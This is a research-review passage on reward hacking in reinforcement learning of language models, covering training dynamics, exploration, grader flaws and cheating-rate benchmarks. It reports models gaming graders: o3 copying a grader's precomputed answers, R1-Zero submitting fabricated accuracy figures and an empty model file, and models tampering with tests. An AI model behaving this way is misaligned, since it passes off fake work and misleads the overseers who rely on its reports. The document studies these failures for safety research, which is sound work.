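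OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3's written reasoning during capabilities training. The model increasingly reasoned about rewards, grading and oversight outside the scenario it was in. This happened in tests of both ordinary engineering ability and alignment, and even where its reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also became more likely to search its environment for a supposed grader.

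Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, so reasoning about the grader can become common well before exploits do. This reasoning might have spread because it helped the model pass with honest work, as in Meinke's example. It might also have spread without helping. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer effects in which training can amplify a habit the model starts with, even if the habit doesn't affect the reward. Either way, a low exploitation rate during training is weak evidence that the model isn't looking for exploits.

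### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple model to study when training would favor reward-seeking over skills specific to each task. In the model, rollouts either contain reward-seeking reasoning or don't, and each group has its own success rate in each environment. Both success rates improve with practice and can reach the same maximum. The share of reward-seeking rollouts grows when they succeed more often than the others and shrinks when they succeed less often. Progress in one environment partly carries over to others.

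In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a higher success rate than the task-specific skill and that skill is slow to catch up. It can also become dominant from an equal start if it improves much faster. Otherwise, the model learns to do the task well without thinking about reward, and reward-seeking stays rare.

Training on more environments changes this if reward-seeking carries over between them at least as well as specific skills do. For example, learning to repair a web page helps little with proving a theorem, but trying to work out what the checker tests might help with both.

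The two-behavior model gives rough estimates. Suppose ordinary attempts start with a 20% success rate, while reward-seeking attempts always succeed 60% of the time. Before ordinary attempts catch up, reward-seeking builds up a total advantage of about 1.9, summed over time. A habit that starts in 1 in 1,000 rollouts needs a total advantage of 1,013 to reach half of rollouts, so one environment makes almost no difference. If the habit carries over fully between environments and ordinary skills don't carry over at all, each environment adds another 1.9, and about 545 environments are enough. A habit that starts in 1 in 100 rollouts needs only about 58 environments.

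The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments training requires for it to become dominant. The boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities.

With a fixed training budget, adding environments also leaves less practice for each one. Specific skills then stay weak for longer, which gives a general strategy more time to spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) reaches this prediction with a more general framework, which splits the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. The team tested the framework on several training setups.

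The conclusion depends heavily on which skills carry over. *Physics of RL* assumes that improvements in ordinary skill do not help reward-seeking attempts, which its author calls probably unrealistic. If they did help, reward-seeking would win more easily. But one commenter noted that this model of training gives reward-seeking no disadvantage. If thinking about the grader works only by drawing on skills the AI needs anyway, it may not be worth the extra reasoning. The same commenter added that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might favor general competence instead.

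Yudelson and Ivanov trained models on a deliberately wide range of flawed environments, and the models still carried over only part of what they had learned. That is some evidence against a strong effect, although the range may have been too narrow, and they did not compare it with a smaller one. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, which is to give a model a weak habit of reward-seeking, measure how much the habit helps in each environment, and then train on increasingly large sets of environments to see whether larger sets allow a weaker starting habit to become dominant.

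## Whether more compute and better exploration reach beyond the starting model

Reasoning about the grader makes a rare exploit more likely only if the model already tends to reason that way. Without that tendency, reinforcement learning might still find new behavior if the run is long enough or if training rewards the model for trying unusual things. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of whether training lets a model honestly solve problems it could not solve before.

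This evidence is relevant to exploits because an update depends on how much reward an attempt earned, not on how it earned it. If the starting model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and uses a test-tampering trick equally rarely, the two are equally hard to find by sampling.

The analogy has limits. When honest solutions are rare, it is usually because the model lacks knowledge or makes mistakes. An exploit may be easy but rare only because the model seldom thinks of it or has learned not to cheat, as with the EleutherAI model that exploited far more often once it was prompted to look for exploits. Exploits are also more reusable. A program that ends early with a success code passes every task with the same flaw, while solving one geometry problem helps only a little with the next. For both reasons, studies of honest work may understate how easily training finds exploits. On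 the other hand, mathematics problem sets include easy problems that teach skills needed for the hard ones, and a complicated exploit may have no easier version to practice on.

### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a pessimistic answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. According to the summary in Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models did better with hundreds of attempts and could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On two standard sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts, only 0% to 1% of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by the starting model.

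An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 98% but lowers the second to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 31% to 49%. With four attempts, the starting model is slightly ahead. With 256, the starting model solves nearly all of the problems, while the trained model solves about 61%.

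Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern on the training problems themselves. They compared how many problems a run had solved at least once by each point in training with how many the starting model solved in the same number of attempts. The run was ahead at first but eventually fell behind.

That happens because training on some problems changes how the model answers others. A problem with no correct attempts produces no update from the reward, so without this effect the model would keep sampling answers to it as the starting model does. But Song and colleagues found that as the model settled into fewer ways of answering the problems it could solve, its answers also became less varied on problems it had never solved. For the coding agent, success on easy tasks could therefore make a rare exploit even rarer on hard ones.

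Pass@k can miss rare behavior. If a model fails a problem $k$ times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/k$, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, that is 0.3%, or three times the propensity of exploit A. After eight failures, it is about 31%. These studies may therefore count a problem as unsolved even though the starting model solves it fairly often, and none of them can detect anything as rare as exploit B on a single problem.

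### Twenty released models

Yang compared 20 publicly released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. All of the starting models already wrote out long reasoning before answering, and Yue and colleagues had not tested starting models of this kind. Each model made eight attempts at every problem, under a token limit.

The study splits each improvement into three parts. Finishing means reaching an answer before the tokens run out. Reliability means being right more often after finishing. Reach means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Eight attempts can miss a solvable problem by chance, so the formula subtracts the same quantity with the two models swapped:

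$$\text{reach}=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{q\in U}s_{\mathrm{RL}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}s_{\mathrm{start}}(q)\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $U$ is the set of problems the starting model left unsolved, $U'$ is the set the trained model left unsolved, and $s(q)$ is a model's success rate on problem $q$.

The gain from reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On the main physics set, with the token limit used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. When the limit was only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models closed most of that gap without any training when given more tokens.

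Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. In most of the other cases, the difference between the models either disappeared when both answered again or was due to the form of the answer. Only five of the 144 were real physics problems that the starting model still got wrong.

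The strict definition of reach makes the result look somewhat more negative than it is. If the starting model never got a problem right but ran out of tokens on even one attempt, solving it later does not count as reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most models and a third in those trained under tight limits. However, in 56 of the 57 such cases checked where a single step decided the outcome, the starting model had already written that step in one of its attempts.

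In a smaller experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried several ways of giving it the missing knowledge. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not help with 293 other hard problems. One version rewarded the model for describing the physical setup correctly, but the model learned to exploit the scorer instead. This was only one run, but it fits the idea that an exploit can be easier to reach than the skill a reward is meant to teach.

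### Longer training and larger models

The models Yang studied had learned to reason before reinforcement learning began. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a model that had only been pretrained and rarely wrote step-by-step solutions. The model had a trillion parameters, far more than those in most such studies.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in training to see whether the model was gaining new abilities or using old ones more reliably. It rose at first and then leveled off, while the success rate with one attempt kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then learns to use them more reliably. They also think pretraining sets a hard upper bound, because reinforcement learning cannot produce mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

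The early rise may partly reflect longer answers. The training was designed to encourage long reasoning, and the token limit rose in stages from 4,000 to 64,000. A model that has learned to reason at length will solve some problems that it could not solve in a few lines, even if every individual step was familiar. Solving them would still count as new behavior, but a model already trained to reason has much less room to improve in this way.

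Model size made a clear difference. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, after 3,600 steps, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached 72% after 5,200. Among the models that Yang tested, four of the five with at least 7 billion parameters showed more reach than any smaller one, although part of this came from how they wrote their answers. Longer training did not clearly help. Across 16 of the models, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to reach, but ProRL v2, one of the models trained longest, accounted for two of the five confirmed physics solutions.

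### Tasks with many steps

Results are more positive for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. In the hardest category, the model had to use the result of one search to decide what to search for next, such as identifying a film's director before looking up the director's nationality.

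On 100 such test questions, the trained model solved 81 and the starting model solved 77 when each had 64 attempts per question. With one attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, and it overtook the starting model at around four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite crossover.

The difference is small, however. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that it solved. If training had no effect on which questions were solvable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The counts were the same for questions that needed two unrelated searches, so these results do not show that the gain depends on searches that build on each other.

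The comparison with imitation is stronger. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. Among questions that needed dependent searches, the reinforcement learning model solved nine that the imitation model missed, and the reverse happened only once. The imitation model's searches had also become much less varied. In 64 attempts per question, it produced an average of about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the reinforcement learning model.

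*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports larger gains on longer searches. Its agents search large document collections, sometimes for well over a hundred steps, and summarize their notes when they run out of room. One agent was trained on biomedical questions, with partial credit for each relevant fact in its answer. After three rounds, its best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen.

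Another agent learned to find a single person or thing that fits many clues. Of the prompts that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once in sixteen attempts. Those prompts were not in the training data, so the agent had not memorized the answers. But the starting model would also have solved some of them if given another sixteen attempts. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all of its first sixteen attempts and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next sixteen.

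Greater reliability might explain the results with two attempts, which chance cannot. Suppose a search needs 20 steps to go right, and the starting model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the search in about 1.2% of attempts and has a 17% chance of completing it at least once in sixteen. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95% without teaching the agent any new steps, the agent has a 36% chance of completing the search in a single attempt, about twice the starting model's chance in sixteen.

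*KARL* provides some direct evidence of this kind of improvement. When the starting model did the searching but the trained agent summarized its notes, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Part of the gain therefore came from better summarizing, which is a recurring step.

Exploit C could become reachable in the same way. Its four steps might include finding the test files, reading them and editing a configuration file. Training on honest programming tasks can make an agent better at each of these, which would make the exploit more common without ever rewarding it, unless the agent also became less inclined to interfere with the tests.

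### A few solutions from a teacher

A model most needs to learn something new on the problems it always fails, but those problems produce no update. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by showing the model a small number of solutions.

In each round of their method, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to find out which ones it can solve and how many attempts it needs. The researchers then choose ten problems that it solves only after dozens of attempts and ten that it does not solve at all. A teacher model writes solutions to these twenty, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on a mix of problems that includes hard ones but has enough solvable ones to keep the reward informative. The researchers ran three rounds.

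The new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left a combined 538 test problems unsolved. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before.

Two results are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. One of the five models had a success rate of zero on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, even though it was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its much larger R1. A low token limit would explain this, in which case some of the improvement might be what Yang calls finishing. For another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 more than the new method did on two of the three test sets.

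Still, the method shows that a little outside help can be enough. The same is true of exploits, as the roughly 190 accidental ones in Khalifa and colleagues' training data showed.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the results at the largest number of attempts each study used.

| Study | Task | Attempts per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics | Up to 1,024 | Starting model ahead |
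| Yang | Mathematics and physics | 8 | Reach of at most 2.1 points |
| Tang and colleagues | Mathematics, from a pretrained model | 1,024 | Early rise, then a plateau |
| Zhai and colleagues | Dependent searches | 64 | 81 of 100 solved, compared with 77 |
| *KARL* | Long searches | 16 | Trained model ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, with some teacher solutions | 256 | Gain of 9.8 points |

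The studies that find the clearest expansion either give the model outside information or use tasks with many steps, where small improvements in each step multiply. The most negative results come from single-answer problems and from models that could already reason well. Results also depend on the number of attempts. Training can seem to expand a model's abilities much more easily when the test is sixteen attempts at a long search than when it is 1,024 attempts at a mathematics problem, because the starting model may already be able to do the search but succeed only once in a hundred tries, and so usually fail all sixteen.

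Whether an ability is truly new matters less for predicting exploits. In all of these studies, training might have amplified behavior that had a small but nonzero starting probability, and it would make exploit C common in the same way. But the negative results suggest that ordinary training seldom amplifies behavior that the starting model almost never produces, at least on problems with a single answer. The tool-use results suggest that this protection weakens when the rare behavior consists of familiar steps.

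### What poor coverage costs

A theoretical result gives one reason why the starting model matters so much. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied algorithms that can choose which responses to sample and which to have scored. They measured how well the starting model covers the best policy under a KL penalty with the coefficient

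$$C=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the starting model writes once in 100,000 attempts, $C$ is about 100,000.

Some algorithms can get by with few rewards even when $C$ is enormous, because they choose informative responses to score. Foster and colleagues proved that they cannot avoid the cost of finding those responses. With rewards that range over 1, any algorithm in their framework must, in the worst case, either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

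$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response. The theorem covers policies that multiply the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of these features. This is much simpler than training a whole network, but it includes a language model in which only the last layer can change.

In the proof, only one response among a huge number is good. The algorithm can search through settings of the policy's parameters until one makes that response likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in $d$, or it can keep sampling from the starting model until the response turns up, which takes about $C$ samples.

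For a coding agent, evaluating fewer rewards would not help much. Running a test suite often takes less compute than generating a long attempt, so the compute needed for the search depends mainly on the number of samples.

Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model but collects rewards only when a pair differs in ways earlier pairs have not covered. They proved that methods that only change the training objective and then sample from the resulting policies cannot achieve similar guarantees in reasonable time.

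Real exploits may be easier to find than the hidden response in the proof because there are clues to them. An error message might reveal where the tests are, and other exploits may share some of the same steps. Foster and colleagues showed that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step can rely on coverage of individual steps instead of whole responses. Each step of exploit C has a probability of 1 in 50, so the relevant factor would be about 50 instead of 6.25 million.

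Making each step likelier helps a run find long exploits far more than extra compute does. A run of $n$ independent rollouts has at least a 95% chance of including a given behavior whose propensity is at least $3/n$. If each step of an exploit has a probability of 1 in 50, the coding agent's 76,800 rollouts will probably include a given two-step exploit but not a given three-step one. A run a thousand times larger would extend this only to four steps. If something other than extra rollouts raised the probability of each step to 1 in 5, the original run would probably include a given six-step exploit. Larger samples also bring forward the onset of exploits that the policy already uses.

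### A bonus for rarely seen answers

Ordinary training explores only through the randomness of sampling. One way to make exploration deliberate is to reward the model for answers it has seldom given. Song and colleagues did this for mathematics problems, which have very many possible responses but few different final answers. On average, the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers to a problem, even with many attempts.

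The training program keeps a count, $N(x,a)$, of how often answer $a$ has appeared for problem $x$, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. Each attempt then gets a bonus in proportion to

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

on top of its usual advantage. An answer that has appeared once gets a bonus of 1, and one that has appeared 100 times gets 0.1. The bonus changes the probability of the reasoning but not of the final answer itself. Otherwise, the model could collect it by attaching unusual answers to the same reasoning.

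This simple version helped the models solve more of their training problems but did not consistently improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the models back to wrong answers too often. In mathematics, one failure shows that an answer is wrong, so the models learn nothing from trying it again.

A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus until it has appeared four times and a negative one after that. If every attempt in a group is correct, the bonus is switched off, since it would otherwise penalize the model for repeating the right answer. Another variant penalizes answers that repeat within the latest batch, to keep the finished model's answers diverse.

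Song and colleagues tested both refinements on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The refinements beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32, both early and late in training. With ordinary training, the Llama model did worse overall on test problems after 700 steps than after 100. The refinements lessened this late decline, which the researchers call overoptimization.

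The problem here is that too much training on the same questions hurts performance on new ones. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, the policy is not exploiting errors in the score, which is based on whether the final answer is correct. The result shows that exploration can make a model more robust to long training, but not that it protects against a flawed grader.

### A bonus for unusual representations

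Counting answers would not work well for a coding agent, because two programs that do the same thing can look completely different. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead measured novelty using the model's internal activity.

As the model processes a response, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The method averages these lists over the whole response and compresses the result to 512 numbers, which form a vector $h$. Responses that the model represents in similar ways have similar vectors. For a group of $k$ responses to the same prompt, the method computes

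$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_ih_i^\top$$

and adds a multiple of $h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i$ to the reward of response $i$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group already covers, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A response gets a large bonus if its vector points in a direction that few of the others share.

Suppose there are only two directions, $\lambda$ is 1, and seven of eight responses have the vector $(1,0)$ while the eighth has $(0,1)$. Then $\Sigma$ has diagonal entries 8 and 2, so each of the seven similar responses gets a bonus of 1/8 and the unusual one gets 1/2.

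Tuyls and colleagues first used this measure without any training, to select a diverse set from a large pool of responses. On most of the tasks, finding a correct response from a 14-billion-parameter model took far fewer checks this way than with random selection. They then added the bonus to GRPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, this model solved as many problems with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. Across three test sets, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match the ordinary model's pass@256. It also avoided the usual loss at large numbers of attempts, where the ordinary model solved fewer problems than the starting model.

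Not every novelty bonus works. Zhai and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward whenever an agent retrieved a set of documents that had not appeared in the current batch. On dependent searches, that agent solved four questions that the starting model missed, but missed three that the starting model solved, a worse balance than training without the bonus. Unusual searches are easy to produce, and most are probably useless. The randomness bonus in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds did not help either.

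### New solutions and new exploits

A novelty bonus rewards new exploits as well as new solutions. If a model fools an AI judge with a nonsense string it has never used before, an answer-counting bonus would treat the string as a new answer and give it the full bonus. A bonus based on the model's internal representations would probably also reward a program that tampers with its tests, at least the first few times, because the program's representation would be unusual.

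The effect could be strongest on tasks where every attempt fails. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them. Suppose the coding agent makes seven ordinary attempts and one in which it takes only the first step of exploit C, with the same vectors as in the example above. All eight attempts fail the tests, so their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the unusual attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success would get, however small the bonus is.

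With the bonus, each step of exploit C could earn some reward while it is still new. The agent might then find the steps one after another, as it would if each one disabled some of the tests. But the bonus rewards every unusual way to fail, and there are many, so only a small part of the extra exploration would go toward the exploit.

The exploration bonus for a behavior also shrinks as the behavior becomes common. Useless new behaviors then lose their advantage, but an exploit that passes the tests still earns the ordinary reward. Exploration can therefore make an exploit common enough for the flawed reward to keep reinforcing it without the bonus. It can do the same for a rare honest solution, and if honest solutions become more common first, switching to the exploit increases the reward by less. Whether exploration helps or harms depends on which of the two is easier to find and how their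 rewards compare.

A policy can also exploit a bonus. Song and colleagues excluded the final answer from the bonus's updates for this reason, and the physics model in Yang's experiment exploited a reward that was supposed to teach it a skill. Even a simple addition to the reward can have a loophole. In one test by Tang and colleagues, part of the reward was for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The rule did not require the response to end after the answer, and the model learned to add endless garbled text. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, until the researchers changed the rule to credit only responses that ended properly.

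## How far trained policies are from the optimum, and whether the distance protects

Contaminated data, longer runs and exploration can all bring a policy closer to proxy-optimal behavior, but developers seldom know how far from the optimum it remains. With a pass/fail reward, they can at least put an upper limit on the distance. If the coding agent passes 80% of its tasks, it is at most 0.2 short of the maximum achievable reward. It may already be at that maximum, if the remaining tasks have neither an honest solution nor an exploit. To find the actual distance, developers would need a complete list of the exploits that work, which nobody has for a realistic environment. For an open-ended reward, such as the speed of a program, they don't even have the upper limit. To measure distance in behavior instead of reward, they would also have to know what some optimal policy does.

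### Known optima and planted exploits

Researchers can calculate an optimal policy exactly in a small enough environment, such as the gridworld Absent Supervisor, where the proxy optimum earns an average of 44 points. After training there, Çağatan and Zhao's 7-billion-parameter model finished about 19 points short of that optimum, and their 14-billion-parameter model finished about 4 points short. The larger model also earned more of the hidden reward, which measures the true objective, so a greater distance from the proxy optimum did not protect that objective in this case.

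In larger environments, researchers can plant an exploit that always earns full reward, which gives them one optimal policy for comparison. The model in *Steering RL Training* could always pass by replacing its tests. After training, it did so on 93% of test problems, 7 percentage points short of a policy that always replaces them.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds planted exploits to a widely used set of command-line and coding tasks. A program can detect when an agent uses one, so the measurement does not depend on a human or AI judge. Efroni also varied how much the prompt revealed about the exploit to test whether a warning can prevent exploits it does not mention.

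Planting an exploit lets researchers measure an agent's distance from only one kind of optimal policy. An agent that never uses that exploit may still be exploiting a flaw that nobody planted.

### Searching graders for flaws

Researchers can also examine the grader without training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested deliberately buggy graders for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, each paired with a stricter version. Ray ran the same generated answers through both and treated an answer as a candidate exploit if the buggy grader accepted it and the strict one rejected it. The buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs.

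In a separate test, a search with access only to the reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. But the search drew from a fixed pool of answers in which exploits were probably common. If 87% of the answers in a pool are exploits, two random picks will include at least one 98% of the time. A language model may produce exploits far less often.

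Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source grader, which accepted all ten answers that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether this is a flaw depends on the format the developers wanted. A stricter alternative rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read fewer answer formats.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which three frontier models looked for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the grader's code. They found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, they found them in 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

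A search like this gives a minimum for the distance, because it may miss some exploits. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the Terminal Bench tasks honestly, and the tasks it fails are as likely to be exploitable as the others. The known exploits could raise its pass rate to about 81%, so it is at least 21 percentage points short of the proxy optimum. On one task, the models found separate attacks using fake packages, processes and programs, so fixing one flaw would have left the others open.

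A list of flaws also doesn't show which ones a policy will reach in training. In most of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit became sharply more frequent, although nearly all of the starting policies had already learned some.

### Cheating rates in released models

Most recent measurements count how often finished models cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, training a small model on it and reporting the results. The opportunities to cheat came from common practices, such as leaving the grading script where the agent can read it, rather than from planted exploits.

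A program searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, and a separate check determined whether the work was correct. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log file for certain records, but it found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file.

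Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, exploited in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, while V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. The difference in exploit rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero). But the models' training also differed in ways other than the use of reinforcement learning, and Thaman treats the comparison as observational.

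The benchmark reports a similar gap in each of its four task groups, but those figures are less trustworthy. The confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, or roughly 70 per group. A single exploit would then be 1.4% of a group, yet the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but kept the same opportunities for exploits. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including the five in the table.

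| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own. The overall pattern fits the training results on hard problems, where exploits could raise reward more because honest attempts usually failed. Here, however, the models' parameters did not change, so the same policy cheated more when honest work became harder.

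Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers newer models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists more of the results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

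Small differences near the top of this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

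### Why a cheating rate is not a distance

An agent that often cheats can be further from the maximum proxy reward than one that never cheats. Suppose one agent solves 98% of its tasks honestly and never cheats, while another solves 20% honestly, cheats successfully on 50% and fails the rest. If every task has some way to pass, the first agent is 0.02 short of the maximum and the second is 0.30 short.

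The rate also depends on the environment. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The models were the same in both conditions, so the drop is not evidence of how close their training had brought them to any optimum. The rewards used in that training may also have had quite different flaws from the tests in the benchmark.

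Finally, detection methods don't catch every case. UK AISI, which used an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. NIST likewise cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

### Stopping before the true objective falls

One argument that distance from the proxy optimum protects is that training on an imperfect reward often improves the true objective before harming it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. A policy that stops near the peak of the true objective does better on it than the proxy-optimal policy. How often such a peak occurs depends on the environment and the proxy.

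Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then calculated policies that maximize the proxy plus a bonus for randomness. A smaller bonus increases the pressure to optimize the proxy.

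The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the other 80.7%, no intermediate policy on the path to the proxy optimum had a higher true reward than the fully optimized one, so stopping early could not have helped. The rewards were random, so these percentages do not estimate how often real graders cause harm. The calculations also assumed complete knowledge of each environment, so they do not show how far along the path a training run would get.

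Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe a policy by a vector $\eta$, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the dot product $\eta\cdot R$, where $R$ is the reward vector. The possible values of $\eta$ form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. At first, optimization can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it has to move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

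This suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They stop at the first step where

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\mathrm{proxy}}}{\|\Delta\eta\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R_{\mathrm{proxy}}\|.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior. On the right, $R_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ includes only the part of the reward that affects how policies compare. If the policy moves at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy reward, the left side equals $\|R_{\mathrm{proxy}}\|\cos\phi$. The angle to the true reward may be up to $\theta$ larger, so the true reward could start to fall once $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. With $\theta=30°$, training stops when a change in behavior earns less than half the proxy reward that the best change of the same size could earn.

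The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ might fall, even if the actual true reward is still rising.

If exploits are truly worth no more than failures, the rule would stop training Geodesic's toy policy before the first update. The average rewards in this example are 0 for failing, 0.8 for a faithful attempt and 1 for an exploit. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is then about 71 degrees, and the rule requires a gain of at least 0.71 per unit of change. Starting from 10% faithful attempts and 1% exploits, the policy gradient gains only about 0.59. Without the rule, the policy reached 98% faithful attempts long before exploits took over, so distance protected it for a long time, although the angle alone could not have guaranteed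 this.

The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model. Developers would have to estimate $\eta$ over an enormous number of situations and find a reliable limit on the angle. If they set the limit too small, training could do as much harm as without the rule.

### Limiting how much more likely an output becomes

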